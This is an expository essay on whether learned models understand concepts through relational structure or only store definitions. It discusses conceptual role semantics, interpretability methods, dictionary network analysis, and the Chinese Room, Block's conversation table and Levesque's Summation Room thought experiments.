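# Relational Structure, Stored Definitions and Understanding in Learned Models

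## What the question asks and the terms it uses

According to a long tradition in philosophy, understanding a concept means grasping how it connects with other concepts. On this view, someone who can recite that a bachelor is an unmarried man, but cannot work out that a bachelor has no wife, does not understand the concept. Philosophers and computer scientists now disagree over whether large language models, computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more text, understand anything in this sense or merely store a very large number of sentences. Their debate draws on epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge), cognitive science, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained AI models).

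*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations and returns the matching entry. In one test it gives the right distance for 83% of the inputs. EQUATION has no table and computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air friction, which affects real observations, and EQUATION is right for only 76% of the same inputs. Two imaginary scientists disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because it scores higher. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances come about. They agree on every fact about the systems, so more testing of the same sort would not settle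 their dispute.

Dr Decode's instinct is close to the *relational claim* that understanding a concept requires structure linking it to other concepts, and that a stored definition is not enough. A *stored definition* is a statement of what a word means that a system can retrieve, whether or not the system can do anything else with that statement. A *lookup table* is a list that pairs each possible input with its output, so the only computation is finding the entry. *Relational structure* is the pattern of connections among a system's representations, such as similarity (a wolf is like a dog), inclusion (a dog is a mammal) and inference (if it is a dog, it breathes).

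The *complex-program reply* is an objection to the relational claim, or at least to its use to belittle machines. Its defenders argue that a program complex enough to behave as if it understood already contains the connections in question, whether a programmer wrote them in or the program learned them. On this view, a dictionary and such a program differ only in how much structure they have. The reply makes two claims, and a person can accept one without the other. Whether complex programs contain relational structure is largely a matter for experiment, but whether they differ from a dictionary only in the amount of structure also depends on what would count as a difference of kind.

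### Understanding as seeing connections

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* of the understanding that consists in "seeing connections", a phrase that recurs in this literature. Christian Georg Martin's article in the *Nordic Wittgenstein Review* quotes the remark in context. Wittgenstein was complaining that we lack a clear view of how we use our own words, and he wanted philosophy to arrange those uses so that we could survey them. He was not offering a general definition of understanding, but later philosophers applied the phrase more broadly. Jonathan Kvanvig, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), holds that to understand a subject is to "grasp explanatory and conceptual connections" among pieces of information about it.

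"Grasp" is a metaphor, and Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, tries to explain it in literal terms. Suppose a woman in a coffee shop knocks her table with her knee and spills her coffee. A friend who was not there learns from a reliable witness that the knock caused the spill. The friend now knows the cause, but may still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether the cup would have stayed upright if nobody had touched the table. For Grimm, a person who grasps how one thing depends on another can anticipate how a change in one would change the other, or fail to change it. The friend's knowledge of the cause, as Grimm describes it, resembles a stored definition that is correct and can be retrieved but may not help answer any other question.

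Some philosophers doubt that this ability sets understanding apart from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also reports Emily Sullivan's objection that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, a driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would have noticed had it been green. Kareem Khalifa likewise sees nothing unusual in the abilities that understanding involves. If they are right, the friend in the coffee shop has less of something that every knower has, and the difference between knowing and understanding seems to be one of degree.

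Following a distinction by Jaegwon Kim, some philosophers take the objects of understanding to be logical relations among a person's beliefs, while others take them to be relations in the world, such as the dependence of the spill on the knock. Relational structure, as defined above, is internal to a system and may or may not match anything outside it. *Grounding* is whatever connects a representation to the things it is about.

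Most of this work concerns how people understand subway systems, engines and spilled coffee. Grimm says he has little to say about the understanding of concepts or meanings. Extending the work to concepts is therefore an extrapolation, though a natural one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make it explicitly in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the assumption that understanding is fundamentally a matter of apprehending relational structure, and apply this to concepts. For example, nobody grasps "bachelor" without grasping its links to "man" and "unmarried".

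### What a system contains and what it can do

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about what understanding consists of, as do the two families into which Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding. On a model-based account, a system understands because of its internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. This account favours EQUATION, which explicitly represents how distance depends on time, over LOOK-UP, which does not, even on inputs where the two give identical answers. On an ability-based account, a system understands because of what it can do. This account would seem to favour LOOK-UP only if we considered nothing beyond the test on which it scored 83%, since EQUATION can also answer for times that LOOK-UP's table does not contain.

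The two families can thus reach the same verdict for different reasons. A defender of the model-based account must say which internal properties count, and must account for structure that the system does not use. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who regularly misapplies it. Few would say that person understands the law. A defender of the ability-based account must justify inferring a general ability from a finite set of observed successes. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? Further tests can rule out some answers but cannot leave only one, which is one reason researchers look inside a system even when behaviour is what they care about.

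A good score on a broad enough test is therefore part of understanding if understanding is the ability itself, but only evidence of it, and possibly poor evidence, if understanding is internal structure. The worry that fluent answers might come from "mere retrieval" is old, and it motivates both John Searle's Chinese Room and Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table.

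Some philosophers combine the two families. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that an agent understands a property of a target when it has an adequate internal model of real regularities, the model is stably linked to the target, and the agent can therefore make reliable predictions. He argues that deep learning systems, the many-layered networks that include language models, often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. A combined account suits the relational claim well because it rules out both structure that the system doesn't use and answers that are correct by luck. *Conceptual role*, the part a concept plays in inference, categorisation and action through its links with other concepts, also joins structure to use. Chen and colleagues also allow that a philosopher may add requirements to an account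 from either family, such as conscious experience or the right causal history.

### Three senses of "difference of kind"

Understanding comes in degrees on either account. Chen and colleagues note that a model containing Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one containing only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's, and that an ability can be broader or narrower. A stored definition and understanding may still differ in kind, since a gradual change can lead to a difference in kind, as when cooling water freezes.

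The American philosopher Mortimer Adler faced the same problem when he asked how humans differ from other animals. In a text in The Great Ideas (2022), he says two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. He also separates *radical* differences in kind from *superficial* ones. In his account, a superficial difference in kind rests on an underlying difference in degree, with one thing above some critical threshold and the other below it. His distinction helps separate three claims about machines that people make in the same words.

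A difference of kind may mean **a gap**, with no series of intermediate cases between the two sides. Whole numbers, for example, are odd or even, and none is slightly odd. LOOK-UP and EQUATION are not separated in this way, because a programmer can change one into the other in small steps. If air friction is ignored and g is 9.8 metres per second squared, LOOK-UP's entries for one, two and three seconds are 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres. The table alone has no answer for 2.4 seconds. With a rule that picks the nearest entry, the system returns 19.6 metres. With a rule that draws a straight line between neighbouring entries, it returns 29.4 metres. With a rule that fits a quadratic curve through all three entries, it returns 28.2 metres, the same answer as EQUATION, because the only such curve through those points is d = 0.5 × g × t².

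A series with intermediate cases can still have a **threshold**, a point where a capacity appears that the earlier members lacked. For a fall of ten seconds, the nearest-entry rule still returns 44.1 metres, and the straight line, extended past the last entry, gives 215.6. The correct figure is 490. Both rules become less accurate as the time increases, whereas the curve is correct for any time. This is a difference of kind in Adler's superficial sense, though "superficial" here does not mean unimportant.

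The third possibility is a **missing ingredient**, something that one side lacks and that no amount of structure supplies. For example, someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience will deny it to both LOOK-UP and EQUATION, even if EQUATION acquires the rest of physics. The relational claim is compatible with this view, because it is only a claim that relations are necessary for understanding and leaves open whether they are sufficient.

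The complex-program reply directly conflicts with the idea of a gap or a missing ingredient, but much less with the idea of a threshold. A defender of the reply can grant that enough additional structure brings new capacities, and a defender of the relational claim can grant that the structure accumulates gradually. They may then be describing the same facts, with the first explaining how the change came about and the second explaining what it made possible.

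### How language models work and how researchers look inside them

Anyone can tell LOOK-UP from EQUATION by reading the programs. This does not work for a language model, because nobody writes its rules. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer. A large model has billions of weights, and whatever it has learned lies in their values.

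*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers arrive at those values. In the first stage, called pretraining, they split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token. After "To be or not to", a good network gives "be" a high probability. A formula called the loss function measures the prediction's error, and an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using sample conversations and human rankings of answers, until the network works as an assistant. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which each token's representation takes in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class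 because it was easy", for example, the representation of "it" can come to reflect "class".

Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the argument that a system trained to predict the next token does nothing except predict tokens, and so cannot understand. The argument fails because it leaves out post-training, and because the goal a system was trained on does not fully explain how the system meets that goal. A network could in principle lower its loss by memorising passages, by counting which words tend to follow which, or by learning something general about the subject of the text. Beckmann and Queloz argue that one model can do all of these, with cruder and more sophisticated mechanisms side by side. Whether a model resembles LOOK-UP or EQUATION may then depend on the task.

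To find out, researchers examine *activations*. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for a given input. It changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. Many researchers think that a model represents properties as directions in this space, so that the point for a text about cats lies far along a direction for furriness. A direction that tracks one property or entity is called a *feature*. Models appear to fit more features into a layer than it has units by letting the directions overlap slightly. A single unit therefore usually takes part in many features, so researchers learn little by looking at units one at a time.

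A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to separate a model's overlapping features. It rebuilds the model's activations from a very large set of candidate features, with a penalty that forces it to use only a few at a time. Researchers then read the texts that most strongly activate each candidate and guess at its meaning. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method is disputed. Some candidates split one feature into several, some fail on new data, and some may be statistical artefacts.

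A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Researchers choose the property in advance, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Millière and Buckner stress that this evidence is only correlational, since the model may not use the information. Such a model would be like the person whose brain encodes Newton's law to no effect.

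An *intervention* addresses that weakness. It is a deliberate change to a model's activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. Millière and Buckner cite work by Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Researchers can also strengthen a feature instead of removing it, which they call steering. Templeton and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This result shows that changing the feature can change what the model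 writes. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the feature, because the setting was so far outside the normal range.

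## Arguments that a concept consists in its relations to other concepts

Researchers can find a feature in a language model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, but whether the model therefore has a concept of the bridge depends on what a concept is. The philosophical theory closest to the relational claim is *conceptual role semantics*, which holds that a word or thought gets its meaning from its role in a person's perception, reasoning and decisions. Its defenders include Ned Block, who also imagined the machine that looks up its replies in a table. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), Block traces the theory to Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use, and credits its revival mainly to Hartry Field and to Gilbert Harman, who was following Wilfrid Sellars.

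Block illustrates the theory with the arrow in the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" because of how a system that holds this sentence handles others. If the system also holds "Felix is a cat", it tends to add "Felix is an animal". If it holds "Felix is not an animal", it tends to add "Felix is not a cat". The question "Is Felix an animal?" tends to make it search for "Felix is a cat". On this theory, a mark of any shape with the same effects would mean the same thing.

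A word has many effects that do not belong to its conceptual role. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, compares this role with the culinary role of herring, which covers only what affects human meals or results from them. Amusing a penguin is not part of a herring's culinary role, and the stains that a newspaper leaves on food have nothing to do with the meanings of its words. However, Block does include in a conceptual role what a thought would have led to if the person's other thoughts or experiences had been different.

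Field gave the theory a mathematical form. He defined two sentences A and B as having the same conceptual role for a person if P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C, where P(A | C) is how confident the person would be in A given C. If someone who does not know that Cicero and Tully were the same Roman learns that Cicero has lost his voice, she becomes less confident that Cicero will give a speech, but no less confident that Tully will. "Cicero will give a speech" and "Tully will give a speech" therefore have different conceptual roles for her, although they are about the same man.

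Block reports Harman's calculation that a person with thirty pieces of evidence would need to keep track of a billion such probabilities. Nobody reasons like that, so a defender of the theory must decide whether conceptual roles describe how people actually reason or how they ideally would, a question Block leaves open. If they describe actual reasoning, they may include common mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely.

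Harman and Block also disagree about where a conceptual role ends. For Harman, the concept of red consists partly in perceiving red objects, so its role extends into the world. Block limits roles to what happens inside the body and adds a second component of meaning to connect them with things outside it, because relations among representations may not be enough to make that connection.

### What the entry for "bachelor" leaves out

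The definition of "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is enough to answer some questions about bachelors, but others also require knowledge of marriage, families and the Church.

| Question | What an answer needs besides "unmarried man" |
|---|---|
| What is the word for an unmarried man? | Nothing |
| Is every bachelor a man? | Nothing |
| Does a bachelor have a wife? | A man with a wife is married |
| Can a bachelor be an uncle? | A parent's brother is an uncle, whether or not he is married |
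| Is a baby boy a bachelor? | "Man" here means an adult |
| Is a widower a bachelor? | Whether "unmarried" means never married or not married now |
| Is the Pope a bachelor? | Whether the word applies to men who are not free to marry |

With one more entry, a program that replaces words with their definitions could answer the question about a wife. To settle the case of the widower, it would need a more precise definition of "unmarried". The existing entry is enough to classify the Pope as a bachelor, since he is an unmarried man, but many English speakers would hesitate to call him one, perhaps because they associate the word with men who might marry. A defender of the definition can reply that the Pope is a bachelor and that it is merely odd to say so. The example shows that speakers rely on more links than the entry contains, but it does not show which of those links belong to the concept.

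"Bachelor" is an unusually favourable example for the view that a concept is a stored definition, because it has a short definition that most people accept. Block points out that terms of Newtonian mechanics such as "force", "mass" and "momentum" can be defined only in terms of one another. Students learn them together, by using them to solve problems. He adds that modern scientists cannot understand the old theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, without learning some of the language in which chemists stated it.

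The philosopher Jerry Fodor assumed that people learn a word by learning its definition in terms they already have. But attempts to define ordinary words, such as "chase" as "try to catch", have mostly failed. Fodor drew the surprising conclusion that people must already have a mental equivalent of nearly every word they learn, including "zipper". Block considers it an advantage of conceptual role semantics that it avoids this conclusion. On this theory, a person can learn a word by learning to use it, without any definition.

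### A dictionary is already a network

Stored definitions and relational structure overlap more than these examples suggest. Defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" links it to two other words, each with its own entry. A single definition contains very little relational structure, but a whole dictionary contains a great deal. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé et al., 2014) mapped this structure in four English dictionaries by drawing an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines.

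They first removed every word that did not help to define another. If no entry uses "bachelor", for example, a reader who knows the other words can look it up. Removing "bachelor" may leave "unmarried" with nothing to define, and then they would remove "unmarried" too. The researchers repeated this step until every remaining word helped to define another remaining word, and called what was left the *kernel*.

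A reader can learn the whole dictionary from fewer words than the kernel contains. Suppose a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big". A reader who knows neither word cannot learn them from the dictionary, but one who knows either can learn the other. The reader therefore needs to know at least one word from every such loop of definitions. The researchers looked for the smallest set of words that includes at least one from every loop. No one knows a fast general method for finding this set, and their sets for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the smallest possible.

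| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest defining set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 373 (1%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 452 (1%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 1,396 (2%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 1,094 (1%) |

Someone who already knew the right 373 words could, in principle, learn the other 24,759 in the Cambridge dictionary from their definitions. The figures are approximate because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar and word order. The editors of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries had intended to define every word using a list of 2,000 common words, but the analysis showed that they had not kept to the list.

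Between 65% and 90% of each kernel belongs to a core in which a chain of definitions leads from almost any word to any other. People tend to learn these core words earlier and use them more often than other words. The structure of a dictionary is therefore somewhat related to people's mental vocabulary, although the researchers describe the effects as small.

These results give some support to the complex-program reply. An editor can turn a single entry into a dense network of definitions just by adding entries one at a time, yet a printed dictionary understands nothing. If relational structure is what matters for understanding, either a dictionary has the wrong kind of structure or something must use that structure.

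### What a reader has that a dictionary lacks

Block defines conceptual roles as causal. For example, learning that her neighbour is a bachelor causes a reader to stop expecting to meet his wife. In a printed dictionary, the entry for "bachelor" has no effect on the entry for "wife". Block distinguishes representations on a page, which someone has to read, from representations in a brain, which function without a reader. A program that searched a dictionary and substituted definitions would give the entries a modest conceptual role, because it would get from "bachelor" to "has no wife".

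A reader also knows what kind of link connects two words. In Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues' graphs, the arrow from "unmarried" to "bachelor" is the same as the arrow from "man". The graphs leave out grammatical words, so they would look the same if the entry described a bachelor as a man who is *not* unmarried. The dictionary includes the "not", but a reader has to understand negation to interpret it correctly. She must also know some words before she opens the dictionary. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think that people learn these first words through the senses, so knowing them depends on grounding as well as relations.

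Programmers once tried to supply such links by hand. In a *semantic network*, they stored knowledge as labelled nodes joined by labelled links, such as an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to this practice in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) quotes his proposed test of replacing the suggestive names with arbitrary ones. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, and its knowledge of happiness looks much less impressive. McDermott also objected to programmers calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, and thought they should call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. This passage appears in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), which takes it from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

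A small network fails McDermott's test. If HAPPINESS and IS-A also get arbitrary names, the single remaining link could just as easily record that dogs are mammals. But a defender of conceptual role semantics can accept the test, since on that theory a symbol gets its meaning from its pattern of links, not from its name. Block's system would still draw its conclusions about Felix if someone renamed "cat" and "animal". However, "dog" also leads to "animal", so the system needs many more links to distinguish its symbol for cats from its symbol for dogs. The test therefore shows how little relational structure the early programs contained, but not whether a much larger network would pass.

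Researchers can make McDermott's mistake when they label a feature of a language model, because the label does not prove that the feature plays the corresponding role. The model's builders cannot make the mistake in quite the same way, since nobody names the features in advance.

### Language models and the postage stamp

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply conceptual role semantics to large language models. They argue that reference does not determine the meaning of many words, in reply to critics who held that a system trained only on text cannot acquire meanings because it has no connection to the things words refer to. "Justice" refers to no particular object, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist.

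Piantadosi and Hill's argument applies even to a concrete term such as "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones instead of paper. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so knowing the concept cannot consist in knowing which objects fall under it. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that people recognise a stamp by its role, roughly as something a person pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. The concept then changes when related concepts change. Once credit cards became a form of payment, for example, people immediately knew they could buy stamps with one.

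If this is correct, finding out whether a model has a concept requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, since its design and training data do not settle the question. Piantadosi and Hill think that a model could learn the right relations from text, because people used their concepts to write it. They compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produced. They considered the evidence available in 2022 promising but partial, and did not claim that language models' concepts matched those of humans. On their argument, a model could acquire conceptual roles from text, but it could also predict some of the same text from memorised sentences about stamps and letters.

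Piantadosi and Hill also argue that meaning grows gradually. People had a concept of water long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. The discovery linked the concept to "hydrogen" and "oxygen", but "water" never changed from a meaningless word into a meaningful one. This is evidence against a gap, at least for that concept, but not against a threshold, because someone who knows the formula can work out that splitting water gives twice as much hydrogen gas as oxygen, which nobody could have predicted from the older concept.

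Some of the evidence that they cite concerns similarity between *vectors*, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, trace this approach to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in the 1950s that the contexts in which a word occurs reveal its meaning. A network that learns to predict words from their contexts gives similar vectors to "age" and "epoch" and dissimilar ones to "coffee" and "epoch". The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

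cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. A value close to 1 means the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

Cosine similarity may fall well short of inferential role. It is symmetric, whereas we can infer "animal" from "dog" but not the reverse. "Married" and "unmarried" occur in many of the same contexts and may therefore have similar vectors, even though only an unmarried man can be a bachelor. Millière and Buckner note a further weakness in the older models, which gave each word a single vector. Averaging the vectors in a phrase loses the order of the words, so "a law book" and "a book law" get the same vector.

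Modern language models take account of word order and context, and a vector can encode much more than cosine similarity measures. A model that places "dog" near "animal" may therefore also represent that being a dog implies being an animal, and not the reverse, but the distance between the two words is no evidence that it does.

### The holism objection

The case of the Pope left open which links belong to a concept, and the best-known objection to conceptual role semantics starts from that question. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992, in a book that Block discusses, that the theory leads to *holism*, the view that a word's meaning depends on its inferential relations to every other word in the language. Suppose a zookeeper infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and a small child does not. If every link counts, they have different concepts of a tiger, and since any two people disagree about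 something, no two people would share a concept.

The consequences are hard to accept. If the child says that tigers are harmless, she is not contradicting the zookeeper, because she means something else by "tiger". When she learns that tigers bite, she loses her old concept and gets a new one. Psychologists could not say that people with the same belief tend to act in the same way, because no two people would share a belief.

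One reply is that only some links make up a concept. This works well for "and". Someone who infers "p and q" from p together with q, and infers p from "p and q", knows most of its meaning. The links that make up "tiger" are much harder to list. The traditional candidates are *analytic* links, which hold because of meaning alone, like the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried". The philosopher W. V. Quine challenged the distinction between analytic truths and other truths. Block adds that there may be too few analytic links to distinguish some concepts. Without links such as the one from "cat" to "probably purrs", "cat" and "dog" could end up with the same meaning.

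Other philosophers have proposed different ways to choose the privileged links. Christopher Peacocke selects inferences that a thinker finds compelling without further reasons, and Paul Horwich selects the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Block acknowledges that defenders of conceptual role semantics disagree about how to choose the links, and describes the approach as more a framework than a theory.

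In 1986, Block himself preferred to give up the idea that two people's meanings must be either the same or different. He proposed degrees of similarity along many dimensions, and compared this to how decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of confidence. The zookeeper's concept of a tiger would then be close enough to the child's for them to disagree about whether tigers are dangerous.

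This reply raises the original problem again, because we can't count the links that two people share without first knowing that they mean the same by "dangerous". Comparing whole patterns of links may avoid this circularity. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which researchers matched the word vectors of two languages closely enough to translate between them, without being told which words corresponded. This suggests that we can measure similarity of structure without first assuming that any two words mean the same, though such similarity has limits as evidence of inferential role.

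Fodor and Lepore also objected that conceptual roles do not combine as meanings should. People can understand a new phrase because they understand its parts, but someone may infer "dangerous" from "rattling snake" without inferring it from either "rattling" or "snake". A philosopher who accepts only privileged links can reply that the inference to danger is not part of the phrase's meaning. A holist can reply that the role of "snake" already includes what follows when "rattling" comes before it. The role of the phrase then depends on the roles of its words, but Block concedes that this dependence is trivial and that it does not explain how anyone learns or understands the phrase.

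The two replies to holism differ on whether understanding comes in degrees. If similarity is enough, a child, a canon lawyer and a language model can each have the concept of a bachelor to some extent, and there need not be a definite point at which someone acquires it. If some links are privileged, there is a threshold: a system that cannot infer "unmarried" from "bachelor" lacks the concept, however many facts about bachelors it stores. A person who can make that inference but has never heard of the Pope may still have the concept in full.

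## Thought experiments on whether a complex program already contains the relations

Philosophers who disagree about which links make up the concept of a bachelor can still agree that a system with none of them lacks the concept. According to the complex-program reply, any program that talks sensibly about bachelors must contain some of these links. Its defenders may mean every program with the right behaviour, however large or strange, or only programs small enough to exist. They may even mean that any complex object contains any structure if described in the right way. If that were true, the reply would be correct but worthless, because a rock would contain the same relations as a person.

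### The Chinese Room

The Chinese Room, the best-known thought experiment about programs and understanding, concerns a program designed to have relational structure. In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Readers will say that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a *script*, a representation of what people know about restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* relates these scripts to conceptual role semantics.

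Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the work of such a program himself. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with English instructions for matching the symbols by their shapes. The batches are a script, a story and questions about the story, but he doesn't know this. The symbols he passes back answer the questions, and the answers become so good that nobody outside can tell them from a native speaker's. Yet he understands none of the writing. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program would not understand it either, because it would have nothing more than he has in the room.

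In Searle's Chinese room, the man has a script and rules that connect it to the story and the questions, and he follows those connections every time he answers. The example therefore doesn't show that the program lacks relations. Searle argues that following such connections, however many there are, isn't understanding. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English well, French less well and German less well still. But he insists that the computer has no understanding at all, because it lacks a necessary ingredient.

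One objection Searle had already heard, the *systems reply*, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. If someone suggests that a part of him now does, Searle replies that the only evidence is the quality of the answers, and that he and his critics disagree about whether good answers are enough. He adds that people can also describe a stomach as processing information, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

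Searle's argument from memorising the rules may be weaker than he thought. The philosopher David Cole, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagines the people outside asking in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about Searle or express his memories or opinions, so if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle. His own failure to understand them is therefore no evidence that nobody does. Jack Copeland makes a similar point with the example of catching a cricket ball, where parts of the catcher's brain solve equations that the catcher could not solve on paper.

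These objections weaken Searle's inference from the man to the system, but they do not show that the system understands. Both sides also assume that the rules relate the symbols to one another. Searle's objection is about grounding, because he argues that a person who knows English also knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. To refute the claim that the right behaviour guarantees relational structure, he would need a program that gives the right answers without that structure.

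### Block's table of conversations

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a thought experiment to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

English has a finite number of words, so people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin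 with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can continue this way for the whole hour, whatever the interrogator types.

In Block's view, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man appears to be a genius but needs no talent for chess. Block's main objection, however, is that the machine's processing is too simple. He says it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no programmers involved. He thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem-solving, and regrets that he can't say more about what this is.

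Relational structure is plausibly part of what the machine lacks. If a programmer alters one reply so that the machine mentions a bachelor's wife in one conversation, its replies in every other conversation stay the same, including those in which it denies that bachelors have wives. A person who came to believe that bachelors have wives would answer many other questions differently.

The list itself is full of relations, though. A linguist who studied it would find that "bachelor" and "has no wife" are associated, because the programmers understood both. The machine, like a printed dictionary, contains this pattern but doesn't use it to produce anything. It only compares what the interrogator has typed with the beginnings of stored conversations. Block's machine is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every program with the right behaviour has conceptual roles, but a defender of the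 complex-program reply can still say that the program contains the relations.

Nobody could build it. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure that Block admits is arbitrary, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the number of possible conversations is

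(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this does not matter for his purpose. His opponents were saying what intelligence is, and one logically possible exception is enough to refute a claim of that kind.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that an intelligent system must produce its replies without an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the work. Block answered that anyone who adds this condition has conceded his main point, because the condition concerns how a system produces its behaviour. The condition may also be too strict, since human thinking may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful, in which case people would fail to meet it.

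### Levesque's Summation Room

The size of Block's table matters a great deal for what we can conclude about a machine that someone could build. Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) moves the argument from Chinese to arithmetic, where it is much easier to say what a book of instructions would have to contain. A person who cannot add sits in a room. People outside hand him a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and he must hand back their sum.

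A person asked to add the twenty numbers on a sheet might use what Levesque calls Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. He uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until the twentieth leads him to an entry containing the sum, which he copies out. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person is not adding, even if he has memorised the book.

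But Book A would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ sums. More common estimates are nearer 10⁸⁰, which makes his point stronger. A partial book would not help much. With 10²⁰ entries, about the most Levesque thought anyone could store at the time, the chance of finding a random list in it would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

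Levesque's Book B is more like a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of the sums of any two digits, and instructions for using the table to add numbers column by column. To add 47, 85 and 96, the person starts with the right-hand column and looks up 7 and 5, which gives 12. He then looks up 2 and 6, gets 08, and combines this with the 1 from the 12 to reach 18. He writes down 8 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, he adds 4, 8, 9 and the carried 1 in the same way and gets 22, so he hands back 228. Levesque says that this person is literally adding, since most people learned to add by much the same procedure.

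Books A and B both contain a table, and many other books are possible between them. The table for single digits is only one choice, because the person could treat the numbers as written in a different base.

| What the person looks up | Entries in the table | Columns to work through |
|---|---|---|
| Two binary digits | 4 | 34 |
| Two ordinary digits (Book B) | 100 | 10 |
| Two pairs of digits | 10,000 | 5 |
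| Two whole ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | 1 |
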